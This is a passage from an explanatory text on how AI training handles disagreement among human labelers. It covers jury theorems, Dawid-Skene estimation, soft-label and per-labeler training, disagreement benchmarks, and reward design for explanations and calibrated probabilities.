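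Realists can reply that a false belief need not be anyone's fault. For example, a careful juror may convict an innocent person on convincing but false testimony. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, argues that in some of these disputes one side must believe something false, even though both follow the proper norm for forming beliefs. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that realism can accept faultless moral disagreement in this epistemic sense.

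The juror, though, was missing a fact. In *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, Davis (2015) defends the stronger claim that two people can have all the relevant information, use the same standards and be free of epistemic fault, yet only one of them is right. Kölbel's question is harder to answer here, because no missing evidence explains the false belief. Realists can still maintain their view, but they must allow for moral truths that even ideal reasoning might miss.

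A moral realist can treat the 6–4 vote as evidence of a moral truth only if the labelers' judgments tend to follow that truth. For example, a pool of slaveholders in 1850 would have voted heavily for the wrong answer about slavery.

### When majorities find the right answer

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 100%.

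With eleven voters, a majority needs at least six correct votes. The probability of exactly *k* correct votes is C(11, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(11−*k*), where *p* is each voter's chance of being right and C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from eleven. For *p* = 0.6, the probabilities for six through eleven correct votes are about 22.1%, 23.6%, 17.7%, 8.9%, 2.7% and 0.4%. They add up to roughly 75%, well above the 60% for any one member. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time.

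Under the same assumptions, we can calculate how likely the majority is to be right in the 6–4 vote in the tenant's case. Suppose the ten labelers are independent, each is right 60% of the time whichever answer is correct, and we have no prior reason to favor either answer. The four minority votes cancel four of the majority's six, leaving a margin of two, so the odds that the majority is right are (0.6 / 0.4)² = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. If each labeler is right 40% of the time, that probability falls to about 31%.

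Independence is also doubtful, because all ten labelers read the same file. Even if they vote secretly and can't copy each other, a misleading file can lead most of them to the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic theorem, which allows the shared evidence to mislead voters as long as it helps them more often. Larger groups still do better under this theorem, but only up to a limit. If one file in five misleads its readers, the majority will be right at most 80% of the time, however many labelers vote.

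All of these results assume that a correct answer exists, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the main metaphysical assumption behind them. Without a correct answer, there is no probability *p* of being right to put into the formula. According to the encyclopedia, a standard that a society has constructed can supply the answer if it was in place before the vote, so the answer need not be a moral fact in the realist's sense. A trainer could therefore ask whether the tenant broke the noise norms that residents of his town already share. That question might well have a correct answer, even if the residents disagree about whether their norms are fair.

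The theorem also can't show that a correct answer exists. Suppose the tenant's question has none, and 60% of a large population would answer "unreasonable" because they care more about quiet than about freedom at home. A majority of 11 people drawn at random will answer "unreasonable" about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 98% of the time, the same figures as before. As the pool grows, the majority becomes more likely to give one particular answer, whether that answer is correct or only reflects the most common preference. So agreement between large pools doesn't prove that they have found anything beyond public opinion.

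### Absent answers and undiscoverable answers

Two of Dworkin's examples show the difference between a question with no answer and one whose answer nobody will ever know. Richard III either murdered the princes in the Tower or he didn't, even if historians can never establish which. But David Copperfield exists only in a novel that never mentions his blood type and gives no reason to think one type more likely than another, so there is no fact about which type he had.

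Dworkin and the moral realists would say that the tenant's question has a correct answer, as the question about Richard's crime does. For Hart, if the case falls in a gap in the law, the question is closer to the one about David's blood type, which has no answer, except that a judge has the authority to supply one. Kölbel's view allows a correct answer for each person but none that holds for everyone.

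In practice, a question that has a correct answer can be just as hard to settle as one that has none. According to the encyclopedia, the evidence available when people decide may not determine the truth, and in some cases future evidence may never determine it either. Without a known answer, the trainer falls back on votes, and the same votes produce the same label and rewards whether the correct answer is hidden or doesn't exist. A proof that the tenant's question has a correct answer would help only if it also showed which answer was correct.

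If a contested question had a correct but unknown answer, the labelers' vote could count as evidence for it, provided the trainer knew that the labelers were right more than half the time. Testing this requires questions with known answers. The trainer could ask the labelers to estimate the volume of recorded music, for example, but people who do that well may be no better than others at judging what neighbors owe each other. Statistical methods that estimate a hidden true label from patterns of agreement assume that one exists.

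We can't infer the labelers' accuracy from their votes on the tenant's file. Each labeler has a 60% chance of answering "unreasonable" if the conduct was unreasonable and labelers are right 60% of the time, but also if it was not unreasonable and they are right only 40% of the time.

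## How models are trained on disagreement

Estimating how accurate labelers are requires votes on many files, which show how often each labeler agrees with the others. One family of methods uses these patterns of agreement to estimate the correct answer for each file. Other methods don't estimate a correct answer and instead train a model to predict either the share of votes each answer gets or how each person votes.

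### One hidden answer and unreliable labelers

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records, even though observers may record different answers and nobody knows the patient's true response. Researchers later applied the method to crowd workers, and Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, call it a baseline for nearly every new way of combining votes.

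In this model every item has one true label. A share pₖ of all items has the true label k, and labeler j answers l with probability πⱼ(l | k) when the true label is k. Each labeler's probabilities form a table called a confusion matrix, which can capture a one-sided habit, such as blaming tenants too readily. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption is that labelers' answers are independent of one another once the true label is fixed. If yᵢⱼ is labeler j's answer on item i, the likelihood, meaning the probability of the whole set of votes, is:

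L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ pₖ ∏ⱼ πⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

The formula sums over the possible true labels because nobody knows which one is correct. The trainer looks for the values of p and π that maximize L. Dawid and Skene knew neither the true labels nor each labeler's error rates, so they alternated between estimating the error rates from the labels and estimating the labels from the error rates, a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM).

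1. Guess the true labels, for instance by taking the majority vote on each item.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count. πⱼ(l | k) is the share of labeler j's items with true label k on which they answered l, and pₖ is the share of all items with true label k.
3. Use those numbers to recalculate the probability that item i has true label k: tᵢₖ = pₖ ∏ⱼ πⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) ÷ Σₘ pₘ ∏ⱼ πⱼ(yᵢⱼ | m).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. An item with tᵢₖ = 0.7 now counts as 0.7 of an item in step 2.

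Step 3 can overrule a majority. Suppose both answers are equally common and, whichever is correct, the six labelers who found the tenant's conduct unreasonable are right 60% of the time and the other four are right 80% of the time. The six multiply the odds of "unreasonable" by (0.6 / 0.4)⁶ ≈ 11, and the four multiply the odds of "not unreasonable" by (0.8 / 0.2)⁴ = 256, so the minority's answer has a probability of about 96%. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which majority voting fails because most of the crowd are spammers, but the Dawid–Skene estimate still converges on the true labels.

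On a contested question, the same steps count a difference in values as a difference in reliability. Suppose the same ten labelers judge 100 noise disputes. All ten agree on 50 of them, labeling half "unreasonable" and half "not unreasonable". On the other 50 they split 6–4, with the same six always siding with the neighbor.

The method starts by treating the majority vote as the true label, which makes 75 files "unreasonable". The six agree with that label every time, so their estimated error rate is zero. The four agree on only 25 of the 75, so step 2 gives them an error rate of two thirds on unreasonable conduct. In step 3, "not unreasonable" gets a probability of zero on every divided file, because it would require six people with an error rate of zero to be wrong. The estimates then stop changing, and the method labels the 50 disputes that split people 6–4 "unreasonable" with complete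 certainty.

The independence assumption fails here. If each of the four erred independently two thirds of the time, they would disagree with one another on about 79% of the "unreasonable" files, but they never do. The standard procedure doesn't include a check for this, which would show a trainer that the four act as a group.

The likelihood also doesn't determine which set of labels is true. If we swap the two labels on every file and change every confusion matrix to match, L stays the same, but the six are now always wrong about the divided files. Starting from the majority vote steers the procedure toward the solution in which the larger group is right. So the method still has the problem that labelers who are right 60% of the time and labelers who are right 40% of the time can produce identical votes.

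Dawid–Skene assumes that each item has one correct answer and that agreement is a sign of accuracy. It estimates each labeler's error rates and the probability that the conduct in each file was unreasonable, which is different from the share of people who think it was. It rules out the possibility that all four labelers understood the file perfectly and still disagreed.

Xu and Jurgens describe a later extension, NUTMEG, that estimates a separate label for each demographic group. This resembles Kölbel's idea that a claim can be true from one perspective and false from another, although people of the same age or gender may disagree about noise.

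### Vote shares as the target

A trainer who doesn't want to assume a hidden answer can use the vote shares as labels. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, write the soft label for answer k as qₖ = (1/M) Σₘ 1[yₘ = k], where M is the number of labelers and 1[yₘ = k] equals one if labeler m chose k and zero otherwise. For the tenant's file, the soft label is 0.6 for "unreasonable" and 0.4 for "not unreasonable", while the hard label is 1 and 0.

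The model reads the file and predicts a probability for each answer. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy, −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ, where qₖ is answer k's share in the label and pₖ is now the model's probability for that answer. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer with a high share in the label.

| Model's probability for "unreasonable" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
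|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 1.848 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the majority answer. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability p of that answer is 60%, where the derivative, −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), equals zero. This minimum, 0.673, is the entropy of the vote. At 99%, the loss is almost three times as high, mainly because the model assigns only 1% to an answer that four of the ten labelers chose.

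A model learns from many files at once, so the problem is less severe than a single hard label suggests. Suppose there are thousands of files much like the tenant's, each judged by eleven new labelers from a population that favors "unreasonable" by 60% to 40%. By the earlier calculation, about 75% of the hard labels will be "unreasonable", so a well-trained model will predict about 75%. With 101 labelers per file, it will predict about 98%. The model learns from hard labels how likely "unreasonable" is to win the vote, and that probability grows with the number of labelers even if nobody's opinion changes. The soft labels average 60% in both cases.

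A soft label from a small pool is noisy. If six out of ten votes go to one answer, a standard 95% confidence interval for that answer's share in the population runs from about 31% to 83%. Many datasets have only about five votes per item.

Vote shares also don't show how sure each labeler is. In an example from Collins and colleagues, every labeler thinks an image is 51% likely to show one thing and 49% likely to show another, but the vote is unanimous because each person must give one answer. The researchers instead asked 248 people to state probabilities for small, blurry photographs of things like frogs and trucks. Models trained on labels from about six of these people per image performed about as well as models trained on single answers from 51 labelers.

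Models trained on either kind of soft label predicted other people's vote shares better than models trained on hard labels. The average cross-entropy was 2.03 with hard labels, 1.33 with vote shares and 1.37 with stated probabilities. Some of this gain may have little to do with human opinion, since a comparison condition with what the researchers call uniform labels reached 1.60. The photographs also have right answers, so the experiment tested only labelers' doubt about facts, such as whether a blur is a frog or an airplane. It did not test disagreement over questions like how much noise a neighbor should tolerate.

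Soft-label training teaches a model to predict how labelers' votes were split, without assuming that either answer is correct. Their mistakes and misunderstandings become part of the target. The method discards who voted for what, so a 60% share could come from the same six people on every file or from a different six each time.

### A prediction for each labeler

To keep that information, a trainer can train the model to predict each labeler's answer separately. In a common design described by Xu and Jurgens, a shared part of the model turns the item's text into a list of numbers, and a small separate part for each labeler uses those numbers to predict that person's answer. The loss is the sum of −ln pⱼ(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ) over every labeler j who labeled item i, where xᵢ is the item's text and yᵢⱼ is labeler j's answer.

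For the tenant's file, the model might predict a 90% chance that labeler 3 answers "unreasonable" and a 30% chance that labeler 7 does. Averaging these predictions over all ten labelers gives a predicted vote share, but nobody could recover the individual predictions from the share alone.

The separate parts need enough votes from each person to learn from. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Majority Voting* that individual labelers contributed anywhere from 3 to 4,800 labels to GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in online posts, and that one collection of toxic comments had over 8,000 labelers. Another design that Xu and Jurgens describe works better with such data. It represents each labeler as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and feeds it into the same model as the text, so people who vote alike can end up with similar embeddings.

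Belay and colleagues sort labelers into a few clusters by how often they agree and then predict each cluster's answer. They tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages and report better classification than with one prediction per labeler. But they scored the final predictions against majority-vote labels, so they tested a method that preserves minority views during training on how well it finds the majority's answer.

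Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, leaves this last step to the user. As Xu and Jurgens explain, the model predicts each labeler's vote from the text and information about the labeler, including demographics. The user then chooses the makeup of a jury, and its members' predicted votes determine the answer. According to Belay and colleagues, this requires labelers to report details such as their gender, race, education, political affiliation and parental status.

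Suppose the model has learned that people who start work before seven call conduct like the tenant's "unreasonable" 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 45% of the time. On a jury of twelve with six early starters, the expected number of votes for "unreasonable" is 7.5. With one early starter and eleven others, it is 5.75, just short of half. The user has probably changed the verdict by changing the jury, even though the file and the model are the same.

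Jury learning requires the user to say openly whose votes count, a choice that a majority label leaves to whoever recruited the labelers. But it doesn't help the user make that choice. A landlord and a tenants' union would pick different juries, and both juries could accurately model the people they represent.

Methods that predict individual votes assume that people's past votes are a guide to their future ones, but they don't need to assume that one answer is correct. They discard the reasons behind the votes. If labeler 7 always sides with tenants because she has misread a standard clause in the lease, an accurate model will reproduce her misreading, and a jury will count it as a point of view.

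### A competition in predicting disagreement

The LeWiDi competitions ("Learning with Disagreements") test how well these predictions work. In the third, whose results appear in Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 15 teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets:

- **CSC** has about 7,000 short conversations that 872 labelers rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6.
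- **MP** has about 19,000 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, and 506 labelers judged whether each reply was ironic.
- **Par** has 500 pairs of questions, and four labelers rated from −5 to 5 how close each pair was in meaning.
- **VEN** has the 500 sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI*, where four labelers could each choose more than one logical relation.

Participants predicted the soft label of each item in one track and the answer of each labeler in the other. In the soft-label track, the organizers scored MP and VEN by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For the rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. If half the labelers rated a reply 1 for sarcasm, a quarter rated it 2 and a quarter rated it 3, a prediction that everybody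 would choose 2 is off by 0.75 steps.

In the individual track, the score for MP was the share of wrong predictions, and the score for VEN was a version of this measure that allows several labels. The scores for CSC and Par measured how far each predicted rating was from the real one, as a fraction of the scale. Zero is a perfect score on all four. The baseline always predicts the most frequent answer or distribution from the training data.

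| Dataset | Soft labels: best team | Soft labels: baseline | Individual answers: best team | Individual answers: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| MP | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Par | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VEN | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The best systems did very well on Par and VEN, where the same four people labeled every item and explained their answers in writing. They did much worse on MP. When there are two possible answers, Manhattan distance counts each misplaced percentage point twice, so the winner's score of 0.422 means its estimate of the share of "ironic" votes was off by about 21 points on average, compared with about 26 for the baseline. The winner got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent answer.

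Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of labelers made MP harder. Inconsistent labeling may also have contributed. Under the simple model used earlier, Abercrombie's crowd workers would have given answers that didn't match their own views about 15% of the time. If MP's labelers did so as often, even a perfect model of their views would get about 15% of their answers wrong.

The three top teams in the soft-label track all predicted individual labelers' answers first and then combined them. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, for example, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a language model examples of a labeler's earlier answers, asked it how that person would label a new item, and added up the predictions. The winning team found that such examples greatly improved its results, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model,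 got better results by including labelers' nationality and ethnicity. This suggests that, for a trainer building a jury, a person's past answers are more informative than their demographic profile, at least with a large model.

Every labeler in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well the systems would predict the labels of new people. None of the datasets included a moral or legal question like the tenant's.

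### Reasoning models on divided questions

Collecting several votes per item is expensive, so a trainer may prefer to ask a language model how people would vote. Many recent models reason at length before answering, and they are trained partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and coding. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models predict disagreement well.

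They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with RLHF models built on the same underlying models. The RLHF models answered either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. These three conditions were combined with five model sizes, two ways of getting a prediction, and prompts with or without worked examples, for a total of 60 settings. The five datasets covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot replies, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in online posts. Every question was yes-or-no.

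The researchers used two metrics, *VarCorr* and *DistAlign*. If a share p of labelers says yes, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the tenant's file and zero for a unanimous one. *VarCorr* is the correlation across items between this variance and the variance implied by the model's prediction. It measures how well the model predicts which items are divisive, but it doesn't distinguish a 60% share from a 40% share, since both have a variance of 0.24. *DistAlign* is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, so lower values are better.

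Ni and colleagues looked separately at 200 items per dataset where at least two labelers had dissented and the minority share was between a third and a half. The tenant's 6–4 vote would qualify. On these items, the RLVR models had better DistAlign than their RLHF counterparts in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, most of which were less divisive, they had better DistAlign in 62%. Making the RLVR models reason for longer rarely helped, but writing out their reasoning first improved the RLHF models' results on divided items in 70% of comparisons.

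Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with a single answer makes models worse at anticipating several defensible answers. Reasoning in general probably isn't the cause. They read a sample of cases where two of the largest models differed. In 85% of them, the RLVR model focused on the labeling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model considered people's different backgrounds.

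The 18% is a win rate, so it doesn't show that the differences were modest. Averaged over model sizes and without worked examples, the RLVR models missed the true share on divided items by 22 to 26 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The RLHF models missed by 19 to 24 points after reasoning and by 22 to 29 points without it. On four of the five datasets, the RLVR models did slightly better than the RLHF models without reasoning.

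None of these averages is impressive, because on items where the minority share is at least a third, always predicting 50% would never miss by more than 17 points. That rule would be useless on ordinary data, where most items are less evenly divided, but the comparison shows that these models expected too much agreement, or agreement on the wrong answer. ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on thousands of human vote shares, missed by only 9 to 15 points on four of the datasets, but by 25 on hate speech.

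All the RLVR models came from one family, and newer models might do better. Even so, a model's skill at problems with checkable answers is a poor reason to trust its forecast of a divided vote.

### Collapse onto one answer

More recent work on opinion surveys finds a more pronounced form of the same overconfidence. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines majority-default collapse as putting most of the probability on one answer even though a substantial share of real people chose others. The paper uses GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions and responses from 131 countries. In 56.8% of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. On these divided questions, models answering for a country as a whole put too much probability on one option. In one case, the most popular answer had only 30% support, yet the models still concentrated on a single option.

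To counteract this, Wu and colleagues had a model invent several perspectives for each of many demographic groups, predict an answer distribution from each perspective, and average the results. Across four models, this reduced the distance from the real survey distributions by 8% to 26% compared with an earlier method that combines several specialized models. On the full collection, using only one perspective per group worsened the results the most, so treating a group as if it had a single opinion seems to be part of the problem.

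Giving every group equal weight worked better than weighting groups by their share of the population, because the predictions tended to be worse for the heavily weighted groups. A forecast can therefore get the national total right and still be considerably wrong about which groups hold which view.

The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which sharpens a model's probabilities and may also have exaggerated the collapse. If they applied it before reading the predicted distribution, a model that internally favored one answer by 60% to 40% would appear to favor it by about 98% to 2%. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

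*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested for collapse by combining 20 survey questions with five personas each and asking a model to answer each combination 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. A real person with firm views would also repeat herself, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but it becomes one when the trainer uses the persona to represent a whole group of people.

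Another test in the same work avoids that ambiguity. The researchers gave the model a target distribution and asked for answers that followed it. Even when the target was a 30–70 split, the model gave the same answer nearly every time. When they reversed the split, it switched to repeating the other answer.

Collapse was much rarer in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which used 193 survey questions. Models playing a member of a group, such as Germans or people over 30, gave only one answer on 6 to 17 questions, depending on the group. Versions of OpinionGPT, fine-tuned to express particular groups' opinions, did so on at most 7. How often a model collapses evidently depends a great deal on the model and the method.

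Asking a model to state how people's answers split may be safer than having it answer many times and counting the results. Ni and colleagues found that stated percentages beat repeated answers in 98% of comparisons on items that divided people. The comparison somewhat favored the stated percentages, because the prompt for repeated answers asked which label people would most likely choose, and a model that follows that instruction well will name the majority's answer every time.

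### From predicted votes to a decision

Suppose someone solves all of these problems. A model can then read the tenant's file and correctly predict that 60% of the town's residents would call his conduct unreasonable, which residents they are, and how each would answer if asked again in two weeks, but the housing officer still has to decide.

She could follow the majority, or she could hold that a tenant shouldn't be penalized unless at least two thirds of residents condemn his conduct, in which case 60% is too few. She could give more weight to people who have lived below a noisy neighbor if she thinks they know what it is like, or less if she thinks they are biased. She could also read the lease and the diary and conclude that most of the town is wrong.

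Each of these is a view about what the votes are worth, and the training data can't show which is right because it contains only the votes. Dawid–Skene reports a probability that the conduct really was unreasonable, but it does so by assuming that agreement indicates accuracy. Two officers could accept the same perfect forecast and reach opposite decisions, and asking more residents about the tenant's music would not show which officer was right.

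## How the explanation reward works when the answer is known

Shu and colleagues know who wrote each Reddit post, so they don't have the housing officer's problem. Their method, HD-RL, rewards an explanation when readers choose the right answer after reading it. The reward in an older method, linguistic calibration, is based instead on whether readers state good probabilities.

### From readers' choices to a reward

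Shu and colleagues began with 2,260 posts written by people. A language model summarized each post and wrote a new one of about the same length from the summary, giving 4,520 texts. They used 60% of the texts for studying readers, 25% for reinforcement learning and 15% for the final test.

Three commercial models wrote explanations for texts in the first group, as short lists of hints beginning "Look for". Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers read texts with these explanations and made 21,263 decisions. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognized 61.2% of the human-written texts but only 41.2% of the AI-written ones.

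Reinforcement learning produces far too many explanations to show to people, so the researchers trained a simulator to predict what a reader would choose. A frozen copy of Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, converts the text and explanation into 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each turn those numbers into a probability that the reader will answer "AI", and the simulator's prediction, p̂, is their average. As in soft-label training, the loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single decision is

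−[a ln p̂ + (1 − a) ln(1 − p̂)],

where a is 1 if the reader answered "AI" and 0 if the reader answered "human". The formula contains the reader's choice but not the true author, so the simulator learns to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their successes.

On new texts, the simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions. A version given the text without the explanation predicted 60.8%, so the wording of the hints is evidently a strong predictor of what people will choose. The researchers estimate that no predictor could exceed about 72.9% without information about who the reader is.

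The known answer enters the calculation in the next step. Let q be the predicted probability of a correct choice, which is p̂ if an AI system wrote the text and 1 − p̂ if a person did. The reward for an explanation is

r = max(1 + ln q, −5).

The floor of −5 matters only when the simulator predicts that fewer than about one reader in 400 will be right. The logarithm matters more because it makes the same gain in q worth more when q is low. Raising q from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.12, although in both cases ten more readers in a hundred would choose correctly. The reward therefore most strongly discourages explanations that mislead nearly everyone.

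The model being trained, which also starts as Qwen 3.6, writes eight explanations of the same text. Each one gets an advantage,

Aₖ = (rₖ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes explanations with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. This procedure is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Two penalties discourage long explanations and large departures from the original model. The second also makes it harder to win rewards by exploiting the simulator's errors.

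Dividing by σ removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose that for one text, four explanations have q = 60% and four have q = 50%. The first four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If the first four had q = 51% instead, the advantages would be the same, so a difference of one percentage point would count as much as a difference of ten.

### The test with human readers

For the final test, the researchers randomly assigned 693 participants to explanations from four differently trained versions of Qwen 3.6. The participants made 7,455 decisions about 678 new texts. The percentages below come from a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of the texts and the skill of the participants.

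| What the training rewarded | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices by simulated human readers (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| The same, with a simulator trained on a language model's choices | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own verdict being correct | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| A language model's preference between explanations | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

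The 95% confidence interval is 60.4% to 66.8% for HD-RL and 50.9% to 59.2% for the best alternative. The alternative used the same number of decisions, but Qwen 3.6 made them while playing a reader. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time, so it was a poor stand-in for people whose accuracy was close to chance.

The model in the third row was rewarded for getting the answer right, and it learned to judge 85.7% of test texts correctly. But people who read its explanations did little better than chance, so the reward didn't teach it to help readers judge the texts correctly.

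The experiment had no group that saw the texts without explanations, so it doesn't measure an explanation's practical value in Guo and colleagues' sense. The 51.3% from the earlier data is not a substitute because it came from different texts and explanations, and those volunteers were not randomly assigned as a comparison group for HD-RL.

The four groups are also surprisingly uneven in size. HD-RL had 230 participants and the smallest group had 119, which would almost never happen if each person was equally likely to join each group. The researchers may have used unequal chances, which would be harmless. If people instead dropped out of some groups more than others before making any decisions, the comparison would be less reliable.

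### Hints that imply a verdict

HD-RL's explanations never state who wrote a text, but their wording often reveals it. One AI-written post in the study asks for help building a computer processor for a class and mentions that the writer's scholarship depends on their grades. HD-RL's explanation calls this detail an "emotionally calibrated" appeal, which makes it sound manufactured. The explanation from the model trained on a language model's preferences makes the same detail sound sincere, citing it as an example of "specific contextual details" just after telling the reader to look for "emotional authenticity".

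In the original 21,263 decisions, people correctly identified AI-written texts 65.3% of the time when the hints suggested an AI author and 37.3% of the time when the hints suggested a human one. This comparison wasn't randomized, and some texts may have influenced both the hints and people's answers. Still, much of HD-RL's advantage probably comes from implying the right verdict more often rather than from teaching readers to weigh evidence. The test didn't include a later round without explanations, which could have shown whether readers had learned anything.

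For this task, an explanation that hints at the answer is still useful if the hint is usually right. But the simulator treats a reader who understood the evidence the same as one who followed the hint, because both choose the same answer.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Many readers need a probability more than a verdict. For instance, the traveler deciding whether to book a flight had to know whether the chance of delay was below about 36%. Rewarding a reader's stated probability requires a rule for scoring it once the outcome is known.

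An obvious rule is to pay the probability that the reader gave to whatever happened. Someone who says there is a 30% chance of delay would earn 0.3 if the flight is late and 0.7 if it is punctual. Suppose that 30% of flights like this one really are delayed. The average scores for different forecasts are:

| Stated chance of delay | Probability given to the outcome | Brier score (negative) | Logarithmic score |
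|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ |
| 10% | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 30% | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |

Under the obvious rule, the honest forecast of 30% earns less than a false claim that the flight will certainly be on time. The scores in the other two columns are highest on average for the honest forecast. The negative Brier score is −(p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

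Such a rule is called a proper scoring rule. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that forecast world events, gives the formal condition. A rule S is strictly proper if, when the outcome Y follows the probabilities g, the average of S(g, Y) is greater than the average of S(p, Y) for every other forecast p. The trainer can apply the rule without knowing g by scoring each forecast against a single outcome. Over many forecasts, the average score is highest when the forecasts match g.

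Models trained with different proper scoring rules can still forecast differently, because training stops before any model reaches its rule's optimum. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on 7,076 news questions with known outcomes. Before training, the model's stated probabilities differed from how often the events happened by an average of 11 percentage points. Training with the logarithmic score reduced this gap to 4.3 points, and training with the Brier score reduced it to 5.7. But the Brier-trained model was slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones.

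HD-RL's reward is also a logarithmic score, but its "forecast" is the share of simulated readers who choose each answer. When the model can't tell who wrote a text, this reward doesn't favor the explanations that produce the most correct decisions. Suppose AI wrote 70% of the posts that look a certain way. Explanations that lead every reader to answer "AI" make 70% of decisions correct, which is the highest rate possible. But the average reward is highest when only 70% of readers answer "AI", which makes 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of decisions correct.

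Shu and colleagues point out that the logarithm ranks explanations of a single text in the same order as the predicted accuracy. That is true once the text's author is known, but the model has to write its explanation without knowing the author. They leave a comparison with a plain accuracy reward to future work.

### Linguistic calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 40% chance happen 40% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts on related questions. The definition depends on the reader, since a doctor and a patient may infer different probabilities from "fairly sure".

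They worked with trivia questions, which have answer keys. Their system converts a question x into a general request to write a paragraph on the topic, and the model writes a paragraph z. A reader then sees x and z and spreads probability over possible answers, a forecast written f(x, z). The reward is the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gives to the correct answer y:

R = ln f(x, z)ᵧ.

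If the paragraph leads a reader to give the correct answer a 60% probability, the reward is ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51. At 5%, it is about −3.0. A model that can't determine the answer therefore earns a higher reward for writing that either of two candidates could be correct than for asserting the wrong one.

Before this training, the model had to learn to express doubt. The researchers had it write eight paragraphs on each topic, then used a stronger model, Claude 2, to merge them into one. Claude 2 assigned each claim a level of confidence based on how often it appeared, so a claim found in most of the eight might be introduced with "I am fairly certain that". The researchers then trained the original model to imitate the merged paragraphs.

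A simulated reader again replaced people during reinforcement learning. One small model listed the answers proposed in a paragraph, and another assigned a probability to each. These models learned from Claude 2's forecasts, while HD-RL's simulator learned from human decisions. That was a reasonable shortcut here, because copying "60%" from a paragraph takes much less judgment than deciding whether a post sounds human.

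The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small model that is now several generations old. They trained a comparison model on the same questions with a reward for correct answers. Human readers of the two models' paragraphs were about equally accurate, at 60.1% and 59.6%. But the average gap between readers' confidence and their accuracy was 11.6 percentage points for linguistic calibration and 40.4 for the comparison. The second figure is almost exactly the share of wrong answers, as we would expect if readers fully believed every confident paragraph.

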